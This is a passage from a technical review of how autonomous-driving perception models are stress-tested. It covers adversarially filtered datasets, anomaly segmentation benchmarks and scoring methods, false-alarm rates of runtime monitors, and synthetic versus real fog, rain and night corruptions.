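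Researchers use different tests for the vision-language models of 2026, which handle both images and text. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) targets these models' weaknesses, and *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including counting points and completing jigsaws. Even leading models were less accurate on out-of-distribution questions than on in-distribution ones. GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% to 80.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. Because these puzzles differ from the photographs in ImageNet-A, the scores do not show how the same models would do on that dataset or on the road.

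### From single objects to road scenes

In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Steven Basart (2021), who helped create ImageNet-A, names self-driving vehicles as a reason to study such failures. ImageNet-A includes ambulances, school buses and garbage trucks, but each picture has only one label. A car's perception model also has to locate and track every object.

Adversarial filtration also works on object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran EfficientDet-D7 on a large public collection of photographs. In 43,860 images, the detector was more than 80% confident in a box that had the wrong class or matched no labelled object. Annotators then removed images with wrong labels and those in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or badly boxed. This left 7,934 images, or 18%.

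EfficientDet-D7's mean average precision was 53.4 on a standard test and 13.6 on the new set. Detectors that were not used in the filtering also did badly. Mask R-CNN, for example, fell from 37.9 to 15.2. Some of the loss came from objects outside the 80 classes the detectors were trained on, such as a shark that EfficientDet-D7 labelled as an aeroplane. When Lau and colleagues stopped penalising such mistakes, EfficientDet-D7's score rose to 26.6, still only half its score on the standard test.

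Lau and colleagues' dataset is better evidence about driving than ImageNet-A, because people and cars are among its most common objects. Their results also show that a failure pattern found in one type of model may not hold for another. Classifiers had relied too much on the background, but the detector in this study used it too little. Its confidence hardly changed when the researchers replaced the background behind an object, and it ignored the water around an object it had labelled "aeroplane". Texture mattered to both types of model. The detector's confidence fell only modestly when the researchers swapped patches inside an object's box until the shape was barely recognisable.

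The selection rules would need to change for road data. Lau and colleagues left out missed objects because these were too common, especially in crowded scenes, but a test for autonomous driving has to include them. Removing blurred and partly hidden objects makes the test cleaner, but a driver has to deal with cases like a child half hidden behind a van. The test should keep these objects whenever another sensor or a later frame can confirm what they were.

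Unlike Waymo's search for rare scenes, adversarial filtration can find failures that don't fit any category people have listed. However, it requires a correct label for every image in the pool. Websites provide rough labels for photographs of dragonflies, but a car's raw video is unlabeled.

Wrong labels also become a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose 100 images in a pool of 10,000 have the wrong label. If a model misreads 10% of the others, it disagrees with the labels on 1,090 images, and 9% of these apparent failures are labelling errors. If a better model misreads only 1%, there are 199 apparent failures, and half are labelling errors. Peychev and colleagues cite a review of 676 apparent mistakes by two leading ImageNet models, in which 298 turned out to be correct answers, ambiguous cases or faulty labels.

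Like any stress-test dataset, a filtered test cannot measure how often a model fails on the road. Developers who use the method on road data should keep at least one model out of the filtering, so that they can tell a weakness that models share from one specific to a single network. A test built from an earlier version's mistakes can confirm that a new version no longer makes them, but to find the new version's own mistakes, developers have to run it on the unfiltered pool.

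## Tests with objects the model was never taught

Besides using adversarial filtration, researchers can build a hard test by showing the model a kind of object that its training labels left out. ImageNet-O does this with whole photographs. In a street scene, the unknown object fills only part of the picture, and the rest can look just like the training data.

Researchers can also use such tests to check whether a model learns one object at a time, the case in which Koopman's heavy-tail argument is strongest.

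### Noticing an object and avoiding it

A self-driving car with a sofa in its lane has to detect that there is an object there that fits none of its classes. It also has to avoid the sofa without identifying it. A system can do either of these without being able to do the other.

A segmentation model might mark every pixel of a sofa on the road as unfamiliar, but the planner also needs the sofa's position, and the marked pixels don't include distance. Bogdoll and colleagues raise this problem with camera data in general. Lidar measures distance, so it can detect a solid object two metres wide and thirty metres ahead, and the planner can steer around it even if no part of the system has registered that it is unusual. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists only one dataset with anomalies in three dimensions, Spotting the Unexpected, and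 five with flat images.

Knowing what an object is still helps a car decide how to react. A car should brake hard for a concrete block but not for a plastic bag, and it should give a dog more room than a suitcase because the dog may run. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system needs an accurate description of an object to judge whether hitting it would matter and whether it might suddenly move.

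### Five sources of unknown objects

Anomaly segmentation means marking the pixels in an image that belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. Testing it requires images of unusual objects with exact outlines, but ordinary recordings contain few such objects. Researchers have therefore placed objects on real roads, pasted them into photographs, rendered them in a simulator, searched the web for images of them, or removed familiar classes from the training data so that the model never learns them.

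The table below gives the best average precision (also called AUPR) on seven test sets. Most of the scores come from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). Those for StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly are older and come from *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022).

| Test set | Source of the unknown objects | Test images | Best average precision |
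|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Placed on real roads | 275 | 93.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Placed on real roads | 327 | 95.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into photographs | 1,000 | 98.0% |
| StreetHazards | Rendered in a simulator | 1,500 | 15.4% (2022) |
| BDD-Anomaly | Familiar classes removed from training | 810 | 12.9% (2022) |
| RoadAnomaly | Photographs from the web | 60 | 96.4% |
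| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Photographs from the web | 100 | 96.6% |

Lost and Found (2016), the oldest of these collections, contains images of 42 kinds of object placed on roads around Stuttgart and filmed from a car. Everything in the pictures is real, but nobody can safely stage the most dangerous situations, and one region offers limited variety. The objects fill only 0.11% of the image on average. Fishyscapes reuses some of these pictures with finer object outlines. It omits the sequences with children and bicycles because driving models already have classes for those.

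Pasting unfamiliar objects into existing photographs is cheaper than photographing them on real roads. Fishyscapes Static contains images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, with cats, sofas and aeroplanes pasted in from other photographs. But the light on a pasted object often comes from the wrong direction. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) points out that software for spotting doctored photographs can find such objects, so a high score may only mean that a method detects pasting. As a control, Fishyscapes also includes pasted objects from known classes, such as cars, because a method that flags those is reacting to the pasting.

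Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards so that the lighting on inserted objects would match the scene. They placed 250 three-dimensional models in towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rendered each scene again with the object in it. The models include sofas, bathtubs, horses, whales, pirate ships and a lunar module. Bogdoll and colleagues note that most of the objects stand where they don't matter to the driver, often at implausible sizes, and that success on rendered images does not guarantee success on real ones.

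BDD-Anomaly, by the same team, uses only real photographs. The researchers took a large set of American street pictures, removed every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training data, and tested on those images. But no developer would leave bicycles out of a car's training, so the test measures a gap that a real system should not have. Vistas-NP, the largest set in Bogdoll and colleagues' survey at 11,167 images, treats people as the unknown class.

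Photographs from the web cover many countries and include elephants, pianos and tents. But the cameras and viewpoints differ from those on a car, and some of the objects are in the sky. People are also more likely to photograph unusual objects on a road, such as an elephant, than ordinary debris, such as an exhaust pipe.

Most of these sets also define "unknown" as anything outside the 19 classes that researchers use to score models on Cityscapes, so a traffic cone counts as unknown. A company can add cones to its own list of classes, so a failure on a cone in these tests is little evidence of how its cars would handle one.

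### Two ways to score strangeness

For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one number per class, called a logit. A high logit means that the pixel fits the class well. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The simplest anomaly score uses the highest of these probabilities, and a rival score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues uses the highest logit. Both carry a minus sign so that a higher score means a stranger pixel:

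Maximum softmax probability: score = −max p_k

Maximum logit: score = −max z_k

If a model's classes are car, van, truck and person, a familiar delivery vehicle that looks equally like the first three might have logits of (8, 8, 8, 0). An unknown object that fits no class well but looks slightly like a car might have logits of (3, 0, 0, 0). The highest softmax probability is 0.33 for the delivery vehicle and exp(3)/(exp(3) + 3) = 20.1/23.1, or 0.87, for the unknown object. Judged by softmax score, the delivery vehicle is therefore wrongly ranked as more unusual than the unknown object. The ranking is correct when based on the maximum logits, which are 8 for the delivery vehicle and 3 for the unknown object.

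The softmax score fails here because it depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 5 from every logit of the delivery vehicle gives (3, 3, 3, −5). These lower logits indicate a much worse fit to every class, but the probabilities stay the same. A low maximum probability can mean either that the object is unfamiliar or that several classes fit it equally well.

If this explanation is right, the maximum logit should help most when there are many similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found this with classifiers of whole photographs. The maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of place, but the two scores differed by only 0.14 points for one with ten distinct classes. Segmentation networks for driving have only a dozen or so classes, so the advantage there may have another cause. Softmax confidence drops along the outline of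 every ordinary object, where two classes meet, and this causes many false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit can stay high there because one class's logit rises as the other's falls.

The maximum logit can also be wrong. A segmentation network classifies each pixel partly by its surroundings, and Galesso and colleagues point out that it can therefore mistake a large animal in the middle of the road for a vehicle. If the logit for "car" then reaches 9, the animal counts as familiar under both scores.

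### Results on the CAOS benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues combined StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly into the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark and compared six scores. The maximum logit performed best on every measure in both datasets.

| | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards: false-positive rate at 95% recall | 33.7% | 26.5% |
| StreetHazards: AUROC | 87.7% | 89.3% |
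| StreetHazards: AUPR | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| BDD-Anomaly: false-positive rate at 95% recall | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| BDD-Anomaly: AUROC | 87.7% | 92.6% |
| BDD-Anomaly: AUPR | 3.7% | 5.4% |

The other two measures show that the maximum logit was far from practical use, despite its AUROC of 92.6%. Unknown objects fill 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image on average, or about 7,600 of its 921,600 pixels. To catch 95% of those pixels, the method also flags 14% of the rest, about 128,000 pixels, so roughly one flagged pixel in 19 belongs to an unknown object.

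Using the network's "background" class to detect unfamiliar objects worked poorly, even though that class is supposed to cover everything without a class of its own. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary street scenes and should reproduce strange objects badly, also did poorly. Autoencoders work for spotting faults in factory products, but street scenes vary too much for this method.

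When Galesso and colleagues repeated the comparison with other networks, the maximum logit again had the higher AUPR in every case, which makes it a better default. On StreetHazards, though, its false-positive rate was slightly higher than the softmax score's with one network (23.3% against 22.4%) and clearly higher with another (27.7% against 22.0%).

Galesso and colleagues also used the context problem to detect unknown objects, by adding several small prediction heads to one network, each working from a different amount of surrounding image. The heads' predictions mostly match for known objects but tend to differ for unknown ones, since an unknown object may look like a car in context and like something else up close. Pooling the heads cut the maximum logit's false-positive rate on StreetHazards from 23.3% to 17.6%. The predictions also differed for an ordinary street sign, which caused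 a false alarm.

### How far to trust the recent scores

Scores on five of the seven sets exceed 90%, which suggests that the problem is nearly solved on those sets. The scores on the other two, which use simulated scenes and held-out bicycles, are four years old and come from networks trained without examples of unknown objects, so they do not show that these two sets are harder.

No single method has all the high scores. PixOOD, the best method on RoadAnomaly with 96.4%, scores 68.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, which also consists of web photographs. Mu and colleagues' method leads that track with 96.6% but falls to 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The largest gap, for the 2022 method PEBAL, shows that good results on pasted objects need not carry over to real ones. PEBAL scores 92.1% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, according to a comparison in *OoDDINO* (2025),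 but 5.0% on the real objects of the obstacle track.

Many methods learn from street scenes with pasted-in objects, and Mu and colleagues argue that this teaches them to treat unfamiliar texture as the sign of an anomaly. They may then overlook a rubbish bin in the lane because its texture is familiar from bins on the pavement. To counter this, Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by moving roadside objects in Cityscapes into the road. This may have helped on the web photographs, but not with small obstacles. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, their method has a false-positive rate of 11.6% at 95% recall. In an image of 2.1 million pixels, that is about 240,000 wrongly flagged pixels around an object of about 2,300. OoDDINO's rate on the same set is 0.06%, or about 1,300 pixels.

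Methods with low error rates can be slow. OoDDINO passes its initial predictions to additional large vision models, and Mu and colleagues consider such chains of models too slow for a car.

The meaning of "never taught" has also shifted. Mu and colleagues start from DINOv2, a large vision network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images, probably including many sofas. A sofa is therefore unknown only in that no driving label covers it. This is good for safety, but it makes these scores weaker evidence about objects the model has never seen.

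### Object detectors and the CODA dataset

Training teaches detectors to ignore objects outside the labeled classes. If the training images contain traffic cones but the annotators drew no boxes around them, the detector learns to treat cones as background.

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on 1,500 real scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese collection of a million scenes with lidar. The researchers' software deleted the lidar points on the ground, grouped the rest into objects, and located each group in the camera image. It dropped groups that fell on background such as buildings or trees, then any that an ordinary detector had already found. About a tenth of the scenes remained, and people picked 1,057 of them. The other 443 came from two smaller datasets that already had labels for uncommon objects.

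Li and colleagues scored detectors by average recall, the mean of their recall at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Precision would have been unfair because the annotators labelled only the difficult objects, so a correct box around anything else would have counted as a false positive. A box that located a labelled object but gave it the wrong class still counted as a detection.

The best standard detector reached only 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was designed for. The score is low partly because the stricter thresholds require very tight boxes. With a threshold of 0.5 alone, the same detector still found only 23.2% of the objects.

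Some of the drop comes from new countries, new cameras and awkward examples of familiar things, since the same detector scored only 27.5% on the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in CODA. The selection method also matters. Li and colleagues filtered the ONCE scenes by dropping objects that a detector had found, somewhat as Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered ImageNet-A, and the best detector did worse on those scenes (10.2%) than on CODA as a whole. Finally, most of the objects are cones, barriers and similar roadside equipment, and a developer can fix failures on these by labelling them in the training data. The result is therefore better evidence of how detectors handle objects missing from their list of classes than of how often a well-trained car would meet something it couldn't recognise.

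Li and colleagues also tested their lidar-based search as a detector, on the scenes it had not helped to select. It found 44.9% of the large unusual objects, while Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 8.3%. The search uses camera models, but only to rule out candidates. The result supports the idea that a car can locate an obstacle without having a class for it, although the search missed more than half of these objects.

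### Open-vocabulary models

An open-vocabulary detector takes a list of words and searches an image for objects that match them. It is trained on pictures paired with text, so it can respond to words that have no labels in any driving dataset. Xia and colleagues tested several such models on 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. The scenes contain 13,164 common objects and 6,597 unusual ones, such as open manhole covers, tangled wires and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. Together, the objects span 206 classes.

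In the scenes from nuScenes, one of the five datasets, a conventional detector trained on nuScenes found 45.4% of the objects in familiar classes and none in unfamiliar ones. YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary model, found 18.7% of the familiar objects and 10.2% of the unfamiliar ones. The other models that Xia and colleagues tested without driving-specific training found between 1% and 7% of the unfamiliar objects. They also produced many useless boxes, including some around the sky and others around several parts of the same object.

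The two kinds of detector complement each other, so Xia and colleagues merged their outputs and removed duplicates. The combination found 46.7% of the familiar objects and 10.1% of the unfamiliar ones, nearly matching the better detector on each. A similar combination, which produced three-dimensional boxes from cameras and lidar, found 64.8% and 10.6%, respectively.

These numbers probably understate how many obstacles the models detected. A box counted only if its label was also very close in meaning to the correct one, so a sofa boxed as a car counted as a miss. The open-vocabulary models had to search with a list of common classes plus the phrases "object that affects traffic" and "others". A box labelled "others" around a manhole cover would be useful to a planner but would match the words "manhole cover" poorly. CODA ignores the class, so it is the better guide to whether a car could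 avoid an object, while OpenAD is the better guide to whether the car could also identify it.

### False alarms

A monitor that flags strange scenes while the car is driving has a harder task than any of these datasets poses, because nearly every frame it processes is ordinary. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary frames, then at 10 frames a second it raises 0.01 × 10 × 60 = 6 false alarms a minute. If an unknown object blocks the lane once in ten hours of driving, there will be 3,600 false alarms for every real one.

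Waiting for an anomaly to appear in several frames in a row reduces false alarms. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) recommends working with video because an anomaly in one frame is likely to appear in the next. But false alarms can persist too, since a puddle that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next two. If errors in different frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of one in a million, and a car would get one such run about every 28 hours. The actual rate is higher because the errors are correlated. Waiting for the third frame also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres.

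Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that judge a whole image at once. They used large pretrained vision networks to turn each training image into a list of numbers, fitted a probability distribution to those lists, and flagged new images that were improbable under it. Their best monitor had a "false-positive rate" of 16% on Lost and Found. Unlike in the pixel tests, this is the share of images with unknown objects that passed as ordinary when the threshold was set to pass 95% of ordinary images. The monitor misses about one in six images with unknown objects and raises a false alarm on one in 20 ordinary images, or 30 a minute at 10 frames a second. It may also have flagged some Lost and Found images because they show car parks and industrial areas, rather than because of the objects.

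The maximum logit did well pixel by pixel, but as a whole-image monitor on Lost and Found it had an AUROC of 56%, barely above chance. An object that fills a thousandth of the image hardly changes a score for the whole image.

Schmidt and colleagues found that averaging the anomaly scores of all pixels was often worse than guessing at detecting changes that affect the whole image. A probability distribution fitted to the perception model's internal features separated German from Indian streets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%. They therefore propose using two detectors together, one for unknown objects and one for changes to the whole image, such as fog. The second detector often missed light fog, but light fog also had little effect on the model's performance.

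Researchers compared nine whole-image monitors in 2026 on simulated and real driving images. Methods that measure an image's distance from the training data were the most reliable, followed closely by methods that fit a probability distribution. Autoencoders and similar methods were erratic. The test images had artificial weather or adversarial alterations, so the ranking may not hold for unfamiliar objects, such as a sofa in the lane.

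### What a car can do with an alarm

A monitor is useful if it identifies the scenes where the perception model is likely to be wrong. Keser and colleagues tested theirs with a segmentation model trained on German streets and evaluated on Indian ones. The model's mean IoU was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor therefore helps identify errors, but the gain is modest and requires discarding three quarters of the frames, which a moving car cannot do.

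Hendrycks and colleagues name two possible responses to an alarm: a cautious fallback, or leaving the decision to a human. A driver-assistance system can warn the driver to look up, but a driver who gets six such warnings a minute will probably soon ignore them. A driverless car has to slow down, leave more room or stop on its own, and needless braking can cause a rear-end crash.

With 3,600 false alarms for every real one, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in the real case is more than 3,600 times the harm it does in a false alarm. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway almost certainly would not. The car can reduce the number of false alarms by first checking whether the strange region lies in its path and whether the lidar detects anything solid there. If those checks removed 99% of the false alarms, 36 would remain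 for each real one. The car would also dismiss some real hazards, because lidar alone cannot detect a cable or a nail lying flat on the road.

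## Tests with bad weather, darkness and unfamiliar places

Researchers also test whether a perception model can still find familiar objects, such as pedestrians, in fog, rain or darkness. They either alter clear photographs with software or record new images in bad weather. Altering photographs is cheaper and faster, and it lets researchers test the same scene with and without fog, but recordings capture real weather.

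### How bad conditions change an image

Fog makes distant objects pale and reduces their contrast. Koschmieder's law, which *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses to create its fog, gives the colour I that a camera records from an object d metres away:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the object's colour on a clear day, A is the colour of the fog, and β is the fog's density. As the distance grows, t shrinks and the fog's colour replaces the object's own. If a pedestrian's coat is 80 brightness levels darker than the wall just behind her, on a scale from 0 to 255, fog with β = 0.02 per metre reduces the difference to 49 levels at 25 metres, 29 at 50 metres and 11 at 100 metres.

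Raindrops on a lens or windscreen bend light and smear parts of the scene, while a wet road reflects headlights and can appear to contain extra objects. Glare from a low sun pushes pixels to their maximum value, and if a traffic signal and the sky behind it are both recorded as 255, no software can tell them apart.

In the dark, the camera collects fewer photons, and the random variation in their number becomes visible as noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, but one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the picture, because a car at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Mud on the lens hides the same part of every frame, so a pedestrian behind it stays hidden from one frame to the next.

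A network trained on clear days can fail to detect an object that a human still sees well. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers have learned which combinations of those responses indicate a person. Fog weakens the responses and noise adds false edges, so the later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training.

How much a corruption changes an image is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) found that simulated fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave its local structure intact. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with wrong values, changes far less of the image but has a drastic effect on detection.

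### Corruptions computed from clear images

Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of three datasets, including the German street scenes of Cityscapes. The corruptions include snow, frost, fog, several kinds of noise and blur, and JPEG compression. Developers may not train on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar changes.

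The mean performance under corruption, mPC, is the average of the 75 resulting scores. Dividing it by P, the score on the clear images, gives the relative performance:

rPC = mPC / P

relative loss = 1 − rPC

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, had an average precision of 36.4 on clear Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept about a third of its performance (its rPC). The same type of detector kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler pictures. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

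They then repainted the training images with textures taken from random paintings, which makes texture a less reliable clue to what an object is.

| Training images (Cityscapes) | Clear images (P) | Corrupted images (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 52% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% |

Training on both kinds of image raised the model's score on corrupted images by 41% and barely lowered its score on clear ones, although the model had never trained on fog or noise. This suggests that reliance on texture, which also led to errors by the ImageNet-A classifiers, is partly why the model does worse on corrupted images.

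The table also shows that a fair comparison needs absolute scores as well as rPC. The model trained only on repainted images has the highest rPC, but it is worse than the third model on both clear and corrupted images. A higher starting score can also inflate rPC. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2 and a stronger detector from 50.6 to 32.7. Both lost about 18 points, but their rPC values are 50% and 65%.

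mPC gives JPEG compression the same weight as fog, and severe fog the same weight as light fog, regardless of how often a car encounters each. It therefore also does not estimate performance in bad weather.

Two later benchmarks, both called nuScenes-C, test models that locate objects in three dimensions. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) built one by applying eight camera corruptions at three severities to images from the nuScenes driving dataset, and tested 33 models on it. Besides weather, they simulated hardware faults, including the loss of up to five of the car's six cameras. Models that did better on clear images generally did better on corrupted ones, but they did not necessarily keep a larger share of their original score.

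Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, built a benchmark that covers 27 types of corruption in camera and lidar data. They found that motion-related corruptions did the most damage across all models, and that camera-only models were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare detectors.

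### Simulating fog with distance

A simple fog filter lays a cloudy pattern over a photograph regardless of how far away objects are. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such filters with simulations that calculate the fog from the depth and geometry of the scene.

Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to Cityscapes images at three densities. Michaelis and colleagues used it to test detectors they had trained on the original clear images. They had also trained some of these detectors on repainted copies of those images.

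| Fog density (β per metre) | Ordinary training | Ordinary and repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.02 | 18.7 | 26.2 |

The ordinary detector lost almost half its score in the densest fog, while the other lost just over a quarter.

Developers can also train detectors on foggy images, or use software to remove the fog before detection. *FogDrive* compares these options on about 133,000 simulated frames, with the same scenes repeated in different weather. Training on foggy images worked better than removing the fog first, and training on several fog densities worked better than training on one. Two standard measures of picture quality did not predict how well a detector would perform, so a defogged image can look cleaner without improving detection.

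### Recordings made in bad conditions

Seeing Through Fog, also called DENSE, contains recordings from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), the dataset has about 12,000 samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber, where researchers can control the conditions. The same paper gives the visibility in the dataset's real fog as 20 to 100 metres.

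The simulated fog in Foggy Cityscapes is mild. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. By Koschmieder's law, this is about 3/β, where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient. Visibility is therefore about 150 metres in the dataset's densest fog and 600 in its lightest. A model could do well at all three simulated densities and still fail in the real fog recorded in Seeing Through Fog.

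WildDash 2 covers a wider range of problems. In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues selected 5,032 difficult frames from public dashcam videos recorded in more than 150 countries. They rated whether each of ten visual hazards affected a frame severely, slightly or not at all, then compared a model's results on frames with and without each hazard.

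Their measure, panoptic quality, multiplies the average IoU of the matched segments by a factor that falls with every missed or false segment. Suppose a model matches eight of ten segments with an average IoU of 0.8 and predicts two false segments. Each missed or false segment counts as half, so the panoptic quality is 0.8 × 8/(8 + 1 + 1), or 0.64.

The first model in the table below was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of mostly clear daytime street scenes. The second is the same model after further training on a mix of data that included WildDash 2 frames.

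| Hazard | Loss of panoptic quality, first model | Loss after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Covered road surface | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Windscreen dirt or reflections | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Blur | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Overexposure | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 8.8% | 6.3% |
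| Objects hiding one another | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Lens distortion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first model showed no statistically significant differences for unusual vehicles or clothing, the bonnet, or lens distortion. The dataset contains almost no frames with strong distortion, so the result is not evidence that distortion is harmless.

Further training roughly halved the performance losses from covered roads and from fog, rain and snow, but barely reduced the loss from a dirty or reflecting windscreen. This may be because dirt removes information, whereas snow on the road mostly changes the road's appearance. The comparison is not enough to confirm this, because the frames with and without a hazard are different photographs. Frames with rain in the air, for example, are probably also darker than average, which may cause part of the loss.

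A car should be able to detect when dirt blocks its camera's view. Zendel and colleagues trained prototype classifiers to recognise each hazard in an image. The classifier for windscreen problems classed only two of 49 severely affected frames as clean, but it raised a false alarm on 170 of 671 clean frames, or about one in four. These false alarms make it more useful for finding difficult frames to label than for warning a driver.

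### How well computed weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested Cityscapes-trained segmentation models on both synthetic and real corruptions. They applied the same 15 synthetic corruptions to Cityscapes images, at the middle severity, and compared the scores with those on ACDC, which contains real images from similar places in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

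They measured the agreement with a correlation, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Computed corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that computed corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but not for every condition. This is probably too generous, because they correlated absolute scores rather than drops in score. A better model tends to score higher on any test, so some correlation would appear even if the corruptions had nothing to do with weather.

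The individual results also show that a filter's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. The frost filter predicted the results in real fog better than the fog filter did. The low correlation between results with the brightness filter and results at night is less surprising, because that filter makes pictures lighter.

Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors on real images from the American dataset BDD100k. A detector trained only on clear-weather images kept 99% of its score on images labelled "rainy" and 85% on those labelled "snowy", and one trained on daytime images kept 72% at night. The result for rain is weak evidence of robustness because many "rainy" images show only a wet road. Zendel and colleagues had a similar difficulty because rain is often invisible in still images unless it covers the windscreen.

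The computed benchmark correctly predicted that adding repainted training images would help in all these conditions, but not by how much. The score rose by 41% on the computed corruptions of Cityscapes, compared with only 5% at night and 3% in snow on BDD100k. Although the two datasets differ in more than their weather, a developer who relied on the computed benchmark alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

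Synthetic corruptions are useful for finding weaknesses and for a first comparison of models. They are much less reliable for estimating how a car will perform in real fog or at night, so developers need recordings made in those conditions.

### New places and new cameras

Traffic and streets differ between countries. The most widely used datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, come from a few cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore.

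In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models on less familiar data. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, an end-to-end driving model, on Seeing Through Fog and on METEOR, a dataset from India, without additional training. The model misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users and handled unpredictable behaviour poorly. SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model, failed to detect or outline some emergency vehicles with a distinctive local appearance and some road surfaces in bad weather.

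Yoo and colleagues call their examples qualitative and give no failure rates, so the examples are evidence that the failures exist but not that they are common. The test on Seeing Through Fog changed the country, the weather and the cameras at once, so it cannot separate their effects. A more informative test would first use clear days in the new country and then add fog, with the same cameras throughout.

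A network also learns the viewpoint of the car that recorded its training data. If a developer mounts the camera higher, the same pedestrian appears at a different height in the image and against a different part of the road. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in sensor placement significantly reduced performance. They argue that datasets from different vehicles could help train models that are less dependent on one sensor placement.

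WildDash 2 provides some quantitative evidence that varied training data help. Further training with the added frames raised the model's panoptic quality on WildDash 2 from 37.6% to 42.2% and lowered it on Mapillary Vistas only from 35.1% to 34.1%. Those frames were both more international and more difficult, so the gain again cannot be attributed to geography alone.

### Highway distances

Most driving datasets come from cities and have few three-dimensional labels for objects beyond about 80 metres. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026), in *TruckDrive*, point out that a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h needs at least 150 to 200 metres to stop. At that speed, it would cover 80 metres in 2.4 seconds.

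Researchers from Princeton University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics recorded mostly highway driving in eight American states and labelled objects in three dimensions up to 400 metres away. They trained existing detectors on the new data and measured their mean average precision at different distances.

| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
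| Far3D | Cameras | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

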